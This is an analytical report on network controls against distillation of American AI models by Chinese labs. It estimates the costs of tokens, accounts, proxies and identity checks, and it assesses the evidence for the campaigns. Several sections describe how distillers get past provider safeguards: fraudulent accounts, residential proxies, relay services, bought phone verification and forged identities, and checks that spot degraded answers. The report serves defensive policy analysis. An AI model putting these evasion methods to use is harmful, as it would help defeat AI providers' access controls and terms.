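# Network-level controls against AI model distillation by state actors: what they cost the distiller and what they require

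## Distillation through an API and how the requests travel

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to get a smaller system that costs less to run. The practice is disputed when the teacher belongs to someone else. American AI companies and US government agencies accuse Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers from American models, against the sellers' terms and from a country that some sellers refuse to serve.

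A provider runs a frontier model and sells access to it. Its customers' software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and a request and its answer make up one exchange. Providers count and price text in tokens, units of roughly four characters of English. A distiller is anyone who collects the answers for distillation, in breach of the provider's terms. The distiller's requests cross the public internet like any other customer's, so people look to network defences such as refusing requests from certain addresses, detecting disguised addresses, and cutting off the servers in between. Whether these defences can make collection expensive enough to matter depends first on what a request looks like and who can see it on the way.

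### From an answer to a training pair

Suppose a distiller sends the prompt "A tank holds 240 litres. It loses 8 litres a minute through a drain and gains 3 from a tap. When is it empty?" The teacher's answer contains the working and the result: the net loss is 8 − 3 = 5 litres a minute, and 240 / 5 = 48, so the tank is empty after 48 minutes. The distiller saves the prompt and answer together as a training pair, which is one line in a file.

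In training, the student model receives the prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program then adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the token the teacher actually produced becomes a little more likely, and moves on to the next one. Written out, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives it. One pair changes next to nothing. Thousands of them, over many kinds of tank and many other problems, give the student the habit of working out the net rate first.

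*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November 2026, cites a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Once they had the examples, they didn't need to go back to OpenAI. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction, because the answer to one expensive query can be reused.

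Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists several kinds of output that distillers collected from its Claude models besides worked answers. Some distillers had Claude grade other answers against a rubric, which produces a score that a student model can learn to maximise. Some asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished. Others wanted tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on.

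A provider can't prevent distillation by withholding answers, because the answers are what it sells. The student model learns from the same text that a paying customer reads, and the copying happens later, on the distiller's own machines. A single prompt doesn't reveal the purpose. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen many times, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. Any consultancy might send that prompt, and it looked like data collection only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

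A provider can partly limit distillation by hiding the model's raw reasoning and returning only the conclusion, or by giving less precise answers to accounts it suspects, though honest customers then get worse answers when the suspicion is wrong. It can also forbid distillation by contract, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. But a contract only helps against someone the provider can identify and reach. Mostly the provider has to decide who gets an answer at all, based on the network address, account and payment that come with the prompt.

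### One request from Shanghai

Take a laboratory in Shanghai that wants answers from Claude. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

The laboratory's connection has an IP address, a number such as 203.0.113.25 that machines along the route use to deliver traffic. An autonomous system is a network under one operator that announces its own blocks of addresses to the rest of the internet. Telephone carriers, large universities and companies that rent out servers typically each run one. Public registers list which organisation holds each block and in which country, so the provider can immediately identify a request from a Chinese carrier's network and refuse it. Refusing requests by country is called geoblocking. The laboratory can't invent an address to avoid this, because the provider's answers would not reach it.

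A computer can send requests under another server's address. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts the computer's traffic and carries it to a server elsewhere, which forwards it under the server's own address. A proxy server forwards traffic the same way for a single program or connection, with or without encryption of its own. If the server is in Singapore, the provider receives the request from a Singapore address in either case.

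Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. API connections normally encrypt data all the way between the customer's program and the provider's servers, so a VPN or proxy operator along the way cannot read the text it relays. Anyone who carries the traffic can still record the two addresses on its part of the route, the times and the number of bytes.

When a laboratory uses a relay service (called a "transfer station" in China), its encrypted connection ends at the relay. The relay decrypts each request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, using one of its own accounts. The relay's operator can therefore read and keep every prompt and answer.

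Each API request includes a key, a long secret string that the provider has issued to one account, and the provider bills that account. The account is linked to an email address, perhaps a telephone number, and a card or some other means of payment. Payments go separately through banks and card companies, and the name on the card may have no connection to the laboratory. If the laboratory buys access to the model from a cloud company that resells it, the cloud company holds the account and the payment details, and the provider may learn less than it would from a direct customer.

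| Party | Can see | Cannot ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's internet carrier | The laboratory's address, the intermediate server's address, times and volumes | Prompts and answers; that the traffic ends at the provider |
| VPN or simple proxy operator | The addresses on both sides, times and volumes, its own customer's payment | Prompts and answers; the account at the provider |
| Relay operator | The customer's connecting address and payment, every prompt and answer, the account used | What the customer does with the answers |
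| Company that hosts the intermediate server | Who rents the server, and the traffic in and out of it | Prompts and answers |
| Provider, on a direct sale | Prompts and answers, the last server's address, the account, its payment details | The laboratory's own address and name |
| Card company | Who pays whom, when and how much | The requests |

When the laboratory connects through a VPN, no intermediary has both its network address and the text of its exchanges with the model. A relay operator may well have both, but has strong commercial reasons not to disclose them. The model provider has the text, but to identify the laboratory it needs help from another company on the route or a mistake by the distiller.

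### The campaigns on record

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges (about four fifths) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 (around one per cent) to DeepSeek.

Anthropic traced the accounts through correlated IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced some to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax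 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

That is decent circumstantial evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic published no addresses or logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for controls on chip exports. The evidence for exactly how much the laboratories collected looks weaker than the evidence that they were the ones collecting. Their requests came through commercial proxy services that mixed them with requests from unrelated customers, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two.

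Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to two US senators. It attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, according to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The collection ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. In passages of the letter quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic described this as the largest such campaign it knew of and said it targeted software engineering, agentic reasoning (planning and acting over several steps) and long tasks.

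For anyone building controls, it helps to divide these figures out. Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to 640,000 a day, or between seven and eight a second. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is nothing unusual for a person who uses a model at work. (An average hides a good deal. Anthropic described Moonshot's accounts as numbering in the hundreds, which would put each of them at 3,400 exchanges or more.)

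The volume of data is unremarkable too. Even if the average exchange was as long as 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes of text, the whole campaign would total about 5.8 terabytes. That is an average of about 12 megabits a second, which a household broadband line can carry. A network operator would therefore probably not detect the campaign by looking for unusually heavy traffic from one place.

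Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also described attacks in February, and that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced later in the year that it had disrupted further efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). OpenAI linked part of an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

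On 8 September 2026, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, aggregators (businesses that offer many providers' models through one interface) and transfer stations. The agencies say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step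 reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

Official backing gives the accusation weight, and NSA, CISA and FBI may well hold evidence they cannot publish, but some of the detail they did publish is careless. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for download, so distilling it requires no account or proxy. These slips are a reason not to treat the lists of models as a precise record, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened, and Anthropic's separate findings about five of the six companies (all but StepFun) support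 the general charge.

### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's government responded within a day. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice among AI companies everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance.

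Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, found that neither ministry had replied to the allegations against individual companies or to the account of how the requests travelled, and knew of no reply from the companies either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer AP. In June, Alibaba had also given no immediate response to Reuters and none by press time to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, relied instead on Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

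Moonshot has come closest to a substantive denial. According to VOA, it told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. This doesn't rule out that Moonshot collected Claude's answers and gained little from them.

Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. The Straits Times reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told US officials they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

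The reply that distillation is common practice has some merit, since the American companies openly distil their own models. But it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts or disguised addresses, which are the part of the conduct that a network control could affect.

### What "state actor" can mean

A state actor, broadly defined, is either a government body or a company that acts with a government's direction, support or knowledge, so the term covers very different opponents.

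Anthropic's evidence suggests that MiniMax behaved like a company with a product to ship. It bought access on a commercial market and moved to the better model the day after its release. A distiller like this has a budget and will buy less access if the price rises far enough. With state support, such as subsidies or free computing power, the same company might use the same routes and staff but tolerate higher prices for longer. An intelligence service would have little reason to care about the price of a token, and it could set up front companies with real offices and bank accounts, or break into other people's machines and send its requests from there.

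The published accusations are against companies. NSA, CISA and FBI assess that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean the government ordered it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. The more than 300 Chinese records that Reuters reviewed roughly support that description. The Straits Times reports that eight Chinese government agencies issued a policy package in January 2026 promoting distillation for industrial use, but that no government document told companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, a question they would hardly need to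 ask if they were working under orders.

Loose wording obscures whether a state is behind the distillation. In April the White House sent federal agencies a memo about distillation, and the passage Lawfare quotes refers to foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, reporting on the same memo, opened with "China-backed actors", which implies a sponsor rather than just a location. Alibaba is contesting its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That listing is an American judgement about the company's ties to the military, and doesn't establish who, if anyone, ordered 28.8 million exchanges with Claude.

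The six companies count as state actors if the term requires only that a government knew what they were doing, and if the agencies are right to judge that "likely". Nobody has yet shown publicly that a government directed any of them, which a narrower definition would require. The narrower definition matters more for designing controls, because the known campaigns were run by firms that bought access through a market, and a measure that raises prices in that market may not affect an intelligence service that gets access another way.

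## Setting the target: how much cost would be prohibitive

Collection can become prohibitive in three ways. It may cost more than the answers are worth (the value test). It may take so long that newer models surpass the teacher before the student is ready (the delay test). It may yield too few usable answers to improve the student much (the yield test).

The value test suits a company like MiniMax, which can compare the cost of Claude's answers with the cost of the next best method. That comparison matters even to a company with state support, but a government that wants a capability for its armed forces may not compare prices. There is some evidence of military demand. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a US think tank, cites an analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals, which found that the military was seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's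 models.

When a buyer will pay more than commercial value, only the delay and yield tests are much use, and delay works only if the buyer is in a hurry. An agency that wants help finding flaws in old software, for example, might be content with last year's teacher model.

### What goes into the bill

The distiller's total cost can be written as

C = T·p + A·a + B·b + L + D + q·F

where T is the number of tokens and p the price of each (input and output have separate prices), A is the number of accounts and a the price of one, and B is the number of gigabytes sent through proxies and b the price of a gigabyte. L is the cost of lost data, D is the cost of delay, q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size.

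Tokens, accounts and bandwidth have market prices. The other costs have to be estimated, and they can easily be larger. If half the answers are unusable, the distiller has to buy twice as many, so L equals the original token bill plus the cost of finding the unusable answers. Delay can cost even more. If a company expected a new model to earn $10 million a month (an invented figure), a one-month delay would cost it more than ten times the token bill worked out below.

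The expected penalty, q·F, has so far been close to zero. IAPS argues that the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial next to the value of what they took. Sanctions would raise the expected penalty.

### A baseline of 16 million exchanges

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February totaled about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges or the price paid, so the baseline here assumes 2,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per exchange, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. These are round figures for a strong model, and some models cost much more. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

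Input and output then come to 32 billion tokens each. The input costs $128,000 and the output costs $640,000, for a total of $768,000, or 4.8 cents an exchange.

Two of these assumptions could be badly wrong. A model working on software may need to read thousands of lines of code before each answer, so 20,000 input tokens is at least as plausible as 2,000. Many distillers also don't pay the list price. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that relay services known as transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan for each dollar's worth of tokens, and that the cheapest access costs a tenth of the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because their suppliers obtain accounts in bulk.

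The September figures are also much larger than February's. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. The table applies the same assumed prices and 2,000 output tokens per exchange to both campaigns.

| Exchanges | Input tokens per exchange | Cost at list price | Cost at a 90% discount |
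|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2,000 | $768,000 | $76,800 |
| 16 million | 20,000 | $1.92 million | $192,000 |
| 151 million | 2,000 | $7.25 million | $725,000 |
| 151 million | 20,000 | $18.1 million | $1.81 million |

The output figure may be too low, because answers with full reasoning can run much longer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and puts the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns at a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even if all 400 billion were output tokens, they would have cost $8 million at the baseline's output price.

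Subscriptions could lower the distiller's cost. A subscriber typically pays a flat monthly fee, so someone who uses the account to its limit may pay far less per token than an API customer. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies' shared subscriptions saved them money.

### Accounts, identities and bandwidth

A distiller that registers its own accounts has to get each one past the provider's checks. The most basic check is a code sent by text message to a phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of the daily price of paying someone else to complete this check, covering more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

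The average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

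Some of these purchases fail, largely because platforms have learned to recognise virtual phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At a 21 per cent success rate, a successful 26-cent verification costs $1.24 on average if the vendor charges for failures.

The averages cover social networks, shops and other online services, but a Claude account requires more than a phone number. Qian lists a foreign payment card and a matching billing address, and since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Sellers have responded to such checks by using forged documents and recruiting people in poorer countries to pass them. The nearest published price is for iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya, which traders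 sold for under $30 each for use with Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes. An identity that passes Anthropic's check could cost more or less than that.

Phone verification for the 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns would have cost $6,240 at $0.26 each, while bought identities at $30 each would have cost $720,000, nearly as much as all the tokens in the baseline. The distiller's cost also depends on how much it can use an account before losing it. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes two cases from Anthropic's September report. Zhipu used 273 accounts for 770,609 exchanges in ten days, about 2,800 per account. Moonshot spread about 300,000 queries from its own customers over 5,380 accounts in another ten-day period, about 56 per account.

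| Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange at $0.26 | At $4.93 | At $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (Moonshot's customer queries) | 0.5 cents | 8.8 cents | 54 cents |
| 667 (average of the February campaigns) | 0.04 cents | 0.7 cents | 4.5 cents |
| 2,823 (Zhipu) | 0.01 cents | 0.2 cents | 1.1 cents |

With tokens at 4.8 cents an exchange, a phone check adds little to the cost unless the account is very short-lived. An identity check can cost more than the tokens if the provider also closes accounts after a few dozen exchanges. These averages may overstate the cost, since the accounts could have done other work outside the periods Anthropic counted. A relay's customer doesn't pay separately for accounts, because the relay's price already includes them, with their cost spread over all its customers.

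Bandwidth is cheaper still. A residential proxy routes a customer's traffic through household internet connections, so it appears to come from ordinary homes. Karatas's *Proxy Cost Calculator* puts the typical price at $1 to $15 per gigabyte in October 2026. Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* cites market research from 2025 in which the median price for a small purchase fell 53 per cent in a year, to about $4.

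At four bytes per token, the baseline's 64 billion tokens come to 256 gigabytes of text. Carrying it would cost about $1,000 at the median price of $4 per gigabyte, or $3,840 at $15. Encryption and formatting add to the volume, but five times as much traffic would cost only about $5,000 at the median price. If each exchange had 20,000 input tokens, the text would come to about 1,400 gigabytes and cost $5,600 to carry at that price.

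A control that only raises the price of proxies will do little to make distillation prohibitively expensive. Doubling the price of residential bandwidth would roughly undo one year's price decline and add about $1,000 to a $768,000 campaign. Proxy detection can raise the distiller's costs by much more if it makes requests fail or gets accounts closed.

### How much data a student needs

A narrow improvement can cost very little. At the baseline price of 4.8 cents per answer, the roughly 5,000 answers used to build the Shanghai Jiao Tong training set would cost about $240.

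A broader model needs more examples. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that datasets for supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples, such as the water-tank problem) have been on the order of a million prompts. Olmo 3, a fully open American model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning. Buying that much output at $20 per million tokens would cost $400,000, and Lambert considered a dataset ten times larger very reasonable.

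By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were too few to matter much, and Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were large enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training.

However, the number of exchanges overstates the size of the training set. Developers often use many tokens from a strong model to clean or grade existing data, which produces only a few good examples. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure, and those exchanges may not have become training examples.

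A distiller also needs good prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates an attacker's query budget, the total number of requests it can make, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. It shows that a defence can look strong or weak depending on which budgets the tester assumes. Network controls restrict only the query budget, although Lambert thinks that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part.

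### The price of doing without a teacher

The cost of distillation is usually compared with what American companies spent to build the teacher models. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The most expensive collection in the table above, at $18.1 million, is about 0.1 per cent of that.

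But the comparison overstates distillation's advantage. The $18 billion paid for two companies' experiments and several generations of models, while a distiller gets none of the underlying technology and still has to build and train its own model. The White House conceded something similar in its April memo, which says that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

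The cost of training a model is a fairer comparison, though the best-known figure is disputed. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the missing amount is probably small. A billion tokens, half input and half output, cost $12,000 at the baseline's prices, so even 50 billion would add only $600,000. The agencies' objection is stronger if they mean what other companies spent to create a model that could produce the data.

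The value test depends on the cheapest substitute that would improve the student as much. One substitute is hiring experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, points out that Western laboratories pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for this work. Chinese laboratories could hire experts too, but the essay suggests they prefer to distil, as Zyphra does, because it is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

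They would have to build much of that industry first. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which draws on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, reports finding no equivalent of the American data companies. One team had tried local vendors and judged the quality too poor to be worth the trouble. The article still describes the problem as solvable, since the business needs little capital or rare technology and would grow if laboratories wanted to buy.

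Another substitute is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The distiller can run it on its own machines, without an account or a proxy. It might be nearly as useful as Claude for mathematics, where many models are already good, but it would be much less useful for a skill that only one or two American models have.

### The dispute over what distillation adds

NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that it significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. Their published argument rests heavily on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that buys millions of answers at a few cents each has shown only that it values each answer at a few cents or more. It may value them at far more, but we can't infer that from the volume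 alone.

The sceptics' main argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. In the water tank problem, the student would try many times, a program would compare each result with the correct answer of 48 minutes, and training would make the successful attempts more likely. This doesn't require the teacher's working, and the attempts have to come from the student because the training corrects what the student tends to do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* attributes the real leaps in ability to this stage, and concludes that losing access to American models wouldn't massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

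Reinforcement learning does need the student to succeed sometimes, and a teacher can make those successes more frequent. If the student solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of producing anything to learn from in 64 attempts. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers first raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 96 per cent. Without the teacher, the student would need about 3,300 attempts to reach the same chance, or roughly 50 times as much computing.

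The rates are invented, but they show why both sides can point to real evidence. DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked answers, so a teacher isn't essential. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. A laboratory with plenty of chips could accept that, but Chinese laboratories are short of them, and Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power that is far easier to obtain than tens of thousands of smuggled chips. Tighter chip controls would therefore probably make distillers willing to pay more for answers.

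Lambert takes a middle position. He thinks distillation can give a large boost when a laboratory moves into an area where it has little data of its own, such as the advanced physics problems on which American models are far ahead, but that it contributes less and less to the finished model as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind two leading open training sets have found it very hard to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better.

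The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected it. He bases this on release dates and general knowledge of how such models are trained. The agencies may know more, but they haven't published the evidence.

More recent disclosures add to the evidence that companies want these answers, including for reinforcement learning. Infobae reports that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and turned the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude to work on reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and automatic checks from which a model learns. A teacher can therefore help with reinforcement learning even when the student must make its own attempts. Lambert had dismissed earlier evidence of this kind because it involved very few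 samples. Alibaba's campaign was very large, though Anthropic's total doesn't show how much of it served this purpose.

The disclosures also count against part of Interconnected's argument. Interconnected argued that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled because they lacked data, and that laboratories inside large technology companies had much less need to. Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign it has recorded to Alibaba, and has accused Xiaomi too. Still, Alibaba may have bought the answers because they were useful and cheap, not because it lacked data. A comparison of the same model trained with and without the collected answers would do more to show how much a company needed them than any count of exchanges, but none of the accused companies has published one.

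Distillation is probably a valuable starting point, most useful to a laboratory that is short of computing power or entering a new field. Cutting it off would probably slow such a laboratory for a while, but there is little public evidence that it would stop one.

### What each test demands

For the value test, suppose an expert charges $50 to write out one difficult solution. A million solutions would cost $50 million, compared with $48,000 for a million exchanges at the baseline price. If the answers are equally good, collecting exchanges would have to cost about a thousand times more before a company preferred to hire experts.

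A much smaller rise in cost would be enough to deter distillation where an open-weight model is nearly as good as Claude, because the distiller could use that model instead. But the distiller would lose very little by switching, so controls most easily deter a company from collecting the answers it needs least.

The delay test depends on how quickly a teacher loses its lead. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, quotes DeepSeek's estimate that its V4 model trails the frontier by about three to six months. A control that delayed collection by another three months could therefore make a noticeable difference in any skill that depended on the teacher's answers.

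Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, a rate that would fill a million-exchange set in about eight hours. DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July, so it would have needed a little over a day. To make collecting that set take three months, controls would have to hold the distiller to about 11,000 exchanges a day across all its routes, almost 99 per cent below DeepSeek's July rate.

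The yield test turns on leakage, the share of attempted collection that gets through. If a distiller attempts E exchanges, can use a fraction u of the answers and needs N examples, a control succeeds only when

leakage < N / (E·u)

Suppose the distiller needs a million examples and can use one answer in four, so it needs four million answers. To prevent this, the control would have to let through less than 25 per cent of exchanges if the distiller attempted 16 million, and less than about 2.6 per cent if it attempted 151 million. The distiller can also retry failed requests, so the number of attempts is likely to grow as the control improves.

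Providers can also target u. Help Net Security lists measures that the agencies recommend against suspected distillers, such as limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style inconsistent, or quietly passing requests to a weaker model. Network signals can help providers decide which accounts to apply these measures to. The agencies also say that distillers run quality checks to detect such measures, so some will notice and switch to another route.

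No realistic leakage target would protect against a small, well-chosen collection. The Shanghai Jiao Tong set has 10,750 examples, less than 0.1 per cent of 16 million exchanges. A state that wanted one narrow skill and already had good questions could collect that many answers slowly through a handful of expensive but convincing accounts, at a cost that would hardly matter to it.

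## Blocking by country, network and address

A provider's simplest network control is to refuse requests based on where they come from. The provider already has the IP address, can look up its country in well under a millisecond, and doesn't need anyone's help. This stops a laboratory that connects directly from Shanghai, but it is much weaker against a distiller who uses someone else's address, and the campaigns on record came through intermediaries.

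### From an address to a decision

The procedure starts with the address on the connection. Providers that have another company receive their traffic must rely on that company's record of the address. Providers should ignore any address that the customer's software writes into the request, since it can be faked.

A program looks up the address's country in a geolocation database and its network in the routing table, which records the blocks of addresses that each autonomous system announces. If two networks announce overlapping blocks that contain the address, the program chooses the network with the smaller block, because routers also follow the smaller block.

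The program then compares the results with three lists: countries the provider doesn't serve, networks of hosting companies (which rent out servers), and addresses that banned accounts have used. It can refuse the request, challenge the customer, or let the request through and log it. On a website, a challenge might be a puzzle or a code sent to a phone. API requests come from software, often with no person present to respond, so the provider has to send the challenge to the account's owner, perhaps as a demand for company documents.

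A reasonable policy would treat the two kinds of service differently:

| What the address matches | Chat website | API |
|---|---|---|
| A barred country | Refuse | Refuse |
| A hosting company | Challenge | Allow and log |
| An address that a banned account used recently | Challenge | Log, and review the account |
| Nothing on the lists | Allow | Allow |

When a provider refuses a request, the distiller immediately learns that the address has stopped working. If the provider answers and logs the request instead, the distiller gets more answers, but the provider may find other accounts that share the address and can close them all together.

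### How databases locate an address

Companies that sell geolocation data begin with the countries listed in public registers of address blocks. Some network operators also publish lists of where they use their addresses. Database companies can check these claims by timing how long a machine takes to reply to a test server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel in both directions, so a machine that replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. A machine in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply.

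The databases assign one location to a whole range of addresses. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of them against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools whose locations they knew. For fixed connections, the median error was between 3 and 16 kilometres, depending on the database. For mobile connections it was between 179 and 207 kilometres, partly because mobile carriers often put subscribers from a wide area behind one shared address. Errors also varied by region:

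| Region | Observations placed more than 100 km from the true location, across the four databases |
|---|---|
| Europe | 9–20% |
| The Americas | 8–22% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Africa | 66–72% |

These errors matter much less for blocking a country than for blocking a city. Each database put fewer than 1 per cent of the observations in the wrong country, and Asia had the fewest such cases despite its large errors in distance. The mistakes came in clusters. Two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States, and some German addresses appeared as French.

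The accuracy that vendors report also varies by country. According to MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide*, its city database places 96 per cent of addresses in Armenia within 50 kilometres of their true location, compared with 64 per cent in Australia and 55 per cent in Algeria. Outsiders can't easily check such figures on a large scale. An employee of IPinfo, another vendor, wrote on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2026) that the necessary records of true locations typically exist only inside companies.

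But Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in several places to exclude likely VPNs and shared connections, so their result describes people who connect normally. A database can correctly place a rented server in Singapore while the person using it is in Shanghai.

Suppose a distiller sends a share r of its requests through unlisted addresses in permitted countries, and the rest directly from China. If the database misplaces a share m of the direct requests, then

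leakage = r + (1 − r)·m

With m at 1 per cent, a distiller who uses no intermediary gets only 1 per cent of its requests through. One who needs four million answers from 16 million attempts needs 25 per cent to get through, so it has to send only about 24 per cent of its requests through an intermediary. In practice it would send all of them that way, and the accuracy of the database would then make no difference.

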